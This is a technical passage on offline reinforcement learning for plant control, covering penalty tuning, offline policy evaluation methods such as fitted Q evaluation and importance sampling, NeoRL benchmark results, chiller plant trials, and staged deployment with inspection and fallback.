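Suppose an operator uses a learned plant model to train four controllers for the server room, each with a different $\lambda$. At a load of 500 kW, the model predicts a reward of 1.3 per step at 40% fan speed, 1.0 at 70% and 0.9 at 80%. Its networks disagree by 0.2 at 40%, by 0.01 at 70% and not at all at 80%. In the real room, running the fans at 40% overheats the servers and gives a reward of −20 per step.

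| $\lambda$ | Fan speed chosen | Estimated value, with penalty | Estimated value, without penalty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 130 | 130 | −2,000 |
| 1 | 40% | 110 | 130 | −2,000 |
| 2 | 70% | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 80% | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The best $\lambda$ is 2, but an operator who chooses the controller with the highest estimated value will get $\lambda = 0$. A larger penalty can only lower a policy's estimated value, so this rule always selects the weakest penalty available.

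*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) nevertheless reports some success with a similar rule. It describes controllers that decide how long a bus should wait at a stop to keep the service evenly spaced, and ranks them by their average Q-value at the end of training. The top four kept buses more evenly spaced than a controller trained by live interaction, for given limits on waiting time. All the ranked controllers learned from the same data, so their Q-values may have been inflated by similar amounts, which would leave the ranking intact. Controllers that differ in their degree of pessimism are harder to compare this way, because the penalty changes the Q-values.

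### Estimating performance from the log

The fourth column of the table compares the controllers without the penalty. This is called evaluation in a learned model, where the operator runs each policy in the model and adds up the predicted rewards. The two controllers that would overheat the room tie for first place in this column. Training a second model on a separate part of the log would not help, because that part has no records at 40% either.

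**Fitted Q evaluation** (FQE) needs no plant model. It trains a new Q-network for one fixed policy $\pi$, using the target

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \pi(s')\big)$$

and scores the policy by the average of $Q(s,\pi(s))$ over logged states. The target has no maximum, so FQE doesn't search for overvalued actions. But if the policy under test takes an untried action, the target still uses the network's guess for it. With the straight-line network from the earlier example, FQE values permanent running at 40% at 130 and permanent running at 70% at 100. The first figure is exactly what Q-learning produced, so the test repeats the error it should detect.

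**Importance sampling** uses only recorded rewards and trains no network. It weights each record by how much more often the new policy would take the logged action than the old one did:

$$\hat J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_\beta(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 records are at 70% fan speed, 390 at 80% and 10 at 40%, and that the new policy would choose these speeds with probabilities of 0.06, 0.04 and 0.9. Each record at 40% receives a weight of 0.9/0.01, or 90, while the others receive about 0.1. The estimate depends almost entirely on those ten records, and the whole log is about as informative as 12 equally weighted records.

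Suppose running at 40% overheats the room only one time in ten, earning −20, and otherwise earns 1.3. The new policy's true average reward is then −0.65 per step. If one of the ten records shows overheating, the importance sampling estimate is also exactly −0.65. If none does, which happens 35% of the time, the estimate is 1.27, about 1.9 higher, and the policy looks better than running at 70% permanently.

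With no records at 40% fan speed, a policy that always chose that speed would give every record a weight of zero, so its estimated reward would be zero. If the reward were the negative of fan power, zero would be the best possible score.

The method gets worse over longer periods because the weights multiply. If the old controller chose 70% speed 30% of the time, independently at each step, a policy that always runs at 70% has a weight of 3.3 for each matching step. Over an hour of 12 steps, the weights multiply to 1.9 million. Only one hour in 1.9 million would match the policy throughout, so a year of logs, which covers 8,760 hours, would almost certainly contain none. With a deterministic PID loop, the old probabilities are all 0 or 1, so the log contains no direct evidence about any policy that departs from the loop.

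### Selection that did worse than chance

In *NeoRL*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) tested whether FQE could select a good controller. Their data sets are deliberately narrow, meant to resemble the logs of working systems. For each of nine data sets from a walking robot, they kept hundreds of policies from different algorithms, settings and stages of training. They ranked these policies with FQE, then ran them in the simulator to measure their true performance.

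On a scale where the worst candidate scores 0 and the best scores 1, the policy that FQE ranked first scored 0.09 on average, compared with 0.43 for a random choice. FQE's first choice was worse than a random one on all nine data sets, even though these figures exclude policies from the first half of training. The average correlation between FQE's ranking and the true one was −0.005. Taking the best of FQE's top five choices, which would require running all five, raised the average score only to 0.33.

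Searching over hundreds of candidates probably contributes to the failure, because the highest estimate is likely to belong to a policy that FQE overvalues, just as maximizing over many actions tends to select an overvalued action. FQE's estimates also tended to explode, and Qin and colleagues had to clip them to a plausible range. These results come from one robot and one set of FQE settings, but the peer-reviewed version, *NeoRL* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), also concludes that current offline evaluation methods can hardly select the best policy.

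The theory is little help in choosing the penalty directly. A larger log should need less pessimism, and MOPO's best $\lambda$ did fall from 2 to 1 to 0.5 as the log of moderately good data from the running robot grew from 99 to 9,999 runs. But on poorer data from the same robot, it rose from 0.5 to 2.

An evaluation method also has its own settings, which the operator must choose using the same log. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) addresses this choice.

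### How often offline controllers beat the old one

NeoRL also compares offline methods with the controllers that produced the data. Besides the robots, it simulates stock trading, the storage of hot and chilled water in buildings, and an industrial plant with the delays and random disturbances typical of turbines and chemical reactors. For each level of quality, three policies produced the training data. In every domain except the industrial plant, 20% of their actions included random noise.

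The noisy data is a poor baseline because a working plant would run the same controller without the noise. On the best hopping-robot data, the old controller scored 1,551 with noise and 2,294 without. BCQ beat the noisy version on 29 of the 51 data sets and the noise-free version on only 22. The table counts wins of any size over the noise-free controller and over imitation. It includes PLAS, which is a variant of BCQ, and MB-PPO, which trains in a learned model with a KL penalty.

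| Method | Beat the old controller (of 51) | Buildings and industrial plant only (of 18) | Beat imitation (of 51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 45 | 15 | 43 |
| MB-PPO with KL penalty | 33 | 10 | 29 |
| PLAS | 31 | 12 | 28 |
| BCQ | 22 | 1 | 23 |
| MOPO | 12 | 0 | 13 |

Only CQL had a significantly better average ranking than imitation. Its results are encouraging for buildings and industry, but the researchers chose its settings, including the penalty strength, by running the controllers in the simulator. An operator who had to rely on FQE might do much worse with the same algorithm.

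*NeoRL-2* (Gao, Tu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with even narrower data. Deterministic policies generated all its logs, most logs have at most 100,000 records, and a nuclear-fusion task has only 2,000. The tasks add delayed effects, outside disturbances and safety limits, and one log comes from a PID controller. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and a well-trained one scores 100.

| Task | Old controller | Imitation | TD3+BC | CQL | MOPO |
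|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water pipeline, delayed effects | 69.3 | 68.6 | 82.0 | 81.1 | −26.3 |
| Blood glucose, delays and meals | 73.9 | 75.1 | 74.2 | 11.0 | 34.6 |
| Rocket landing in wind | 75.3 | 72.8 | 79.7 | 74.3 | −27.7 |
| Hopping robot, varying friction | 28.7 | 28.0 | 29.5 | 33.0 | 32.5 |
| Masses on springs, PID log | 56.6 | 65.1 | 60.0 | 70.2 | 68.2 |
| Fusion device | 48.8 | 55.2 | 54.6 | 55.9 | −11.6 |
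| Running robot, safe data only | 73.6 | 70.2 | 68.6 | 71.2 | 23.7 |

In the study, 28 of the 56 results from eight offline methods on seven tasks beat the old controller, but only 17 did so by more than five points. No method gained five points on more than three tasks. TD3+BC beat the old controller most often, on six tasks, but mostly by a small margin. These scores also come from the settings that scored best in the simulator. Gao and colleagues say they tested policies there because no offline evaluation method was stable and consistent enough.

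Every method beat the PID controller, even though PID logs are narrow. But the benchmark deliberately uses a mediocre PID controller, and even imitation beat it by eight points, so learned Q-values may account for little of the gain.

The safety task is closer to the server room problem. Its log contains only safe operation, while breaking the limit during a test ends the run with a large penalty. None of the methods beat the old controller, and RAMBO, a model-based method, scored −422.

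*Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) reports that its method has the highest total score on NeoRL-2 and the best result on four of the seven data sets. In its comparison, TD3+BC is the strongest of the earlier methods.

### What two chiller plants showed

Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator and faced the same choices on real equipment. They tested their controller on two chiller plants, one cooling several university buildings and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. It used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other than a rule set that engineers had tuned before the trial.

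The team turned its earlier check for models that ignored the controller's actions into a formal score. They collected a few dozen effects that engineers expected from experience and past data, such as the change in energy use from running one chiller instead of two. They then scaled the model's errors on these effects to make them comparable and averaged them. This score became the main criterion for deploying a new model. Choosing the model's inputs more carefully improved the score but sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error, so selecting models by prediction error could have favoured the worse model.

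The pessimism setting was a multiplier on the standard deviation of ten networks' predictions. The controller used a multiplier of 1, so it subtracted one standard deviation from an action's score and added one to each predicted temperature before checking it against the limit. In the server room, an action with a predicted temperature of 24.6°C and a standard deviation of 0.3°C would pass the 25°C limit at a multiplier of 1 (24.9°C) and fail at 2 (25.2°C).

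Luo and colleagues did not test other multiples on the plants. Weather, demand and equipment changed so much that comparing just two controllers took three months at each site. They alternated the new controller and the rule set daily, dropped the first two hours after each handover, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and load. At that rate, comparing five penalty strengths with the rule set, one after another, would take 15 months.

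The savings were smallest in hot weather and at high loads, and Luo and colleagues suggest this is because the controller has fewer options when equipment runs near its maximum capacity. The controller kept retraining and exploring during the trials, so the savings do not show what a controller trained only on the old logs would have achieved.

### Holding out whole operating regimes

A random split between training and test records hides extrapolation errors because nearly identical records can end up in both sets. In a log with five-minute steps, the record from 10:05 may go into training and the one from 10:10 into the test. A better test holds out a whole operating regime, such as the highest loads, the hottest weeks or a period when one cooling unit was out of service. NeoRL similarly takes its test data from a policy that generated none of the training data.

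Suppose the operator trains a model of the server room on loads of 400 to 550 kW and tests it on the held-out loads. If the model predicts the average temperature at unfamiliar loads, it will predict 22.6°C at 600 kW with the fans at 70%, where the true temperature is 24.6°C. Splitting the same data at random would show almost no error. The test on held-out loads also shows whether the networks disagree more there. If the model's errors at those loads were three times the disagreement, a $\lambda$ below 3 would be too small to cover them.

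Passing the test at 600 kW doesn't guarantee accuracy at 800 kW, which is five times as far from the training data. The air never overheats at the held-out loads, so the test can't show whether the Q-network has learned to avoid overheating. It also can't show what a new action would have done, because the held-out records contain only the old controller's actions.

### Inspecting proposals and limiting control

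In open-loop inspection, the controller receives live readings and proposes settings while the old controller continues to run the plant. A proposal of 40% fan speed at 500 kW would be obvious on the first day and do no harm. In the trials by Luo and colleagues, the building system worked this way until an operator switched on the new controller. The team also regularly compared the new controller's choices with those of the rule set. Several times, the rule set was using settings that the new controller's constraints forbade, so they relaxed the constraints.

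Engineers can also test the controller on conditions that have never occurred. If they set the load to 800 kW and the controller proposes 70%, anyone who knows that more heat requires more airflow will see the mistake. This test can catch mistakes that evaluation from the log misses, because engineers supply the expected answer. But a realistic reading at 800 kW requires changing dozens of measurements together, and engineers can judge a proposal only if they know roughly what the right answer is.

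Open-loop inspection doesn't show where the new controller's actions would take the plant, because the old controller's actions still determine the next state. The results also depend on how errors are scored. In the grid-protection study described earlier, counting errors by sample hid unnecessary trips that were obvious when each episode was judged by its first trip.

Testing a controller on only some of the units shows the consequences of its actions at limited risk. But in a staged rollout like the Tsinghua team's, the units still under PID control can hide a mistake, so a controller that works well with four units may fail with eleven.

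An automatic return to the old controller limits the damage further. At the chiller plants, the building system took control back if the new controller broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount. This works where temperatures rise over minutes, but it comes too late when a protective relay trips the wrong line, because customers have already been cut off. The old controller must also be able to handle the situation. If it ran the fans at no more than 80%, returning control to it at 800 kW would not stop the overheating.

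Two studies examine how to divide a small amount of live operation among several candidates. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers controllers trained offline with different settings, where testing and further training share a fixed number of live steps. For example, testing ten candidates for three days each would use up a 30-day budget and leave no time to improve the best one. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) forecasts each candidate's progress from its recent results and uses the forecasts to decide which to run next. It reports that this method uses the available steps better than committing to one candidate or dividing the time equally.

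Both approaches replace unreliable estimates with measured performance, but only for the conditions that occur during the test, so thirty mild days would not show which penalty strength works best in a heat wave.
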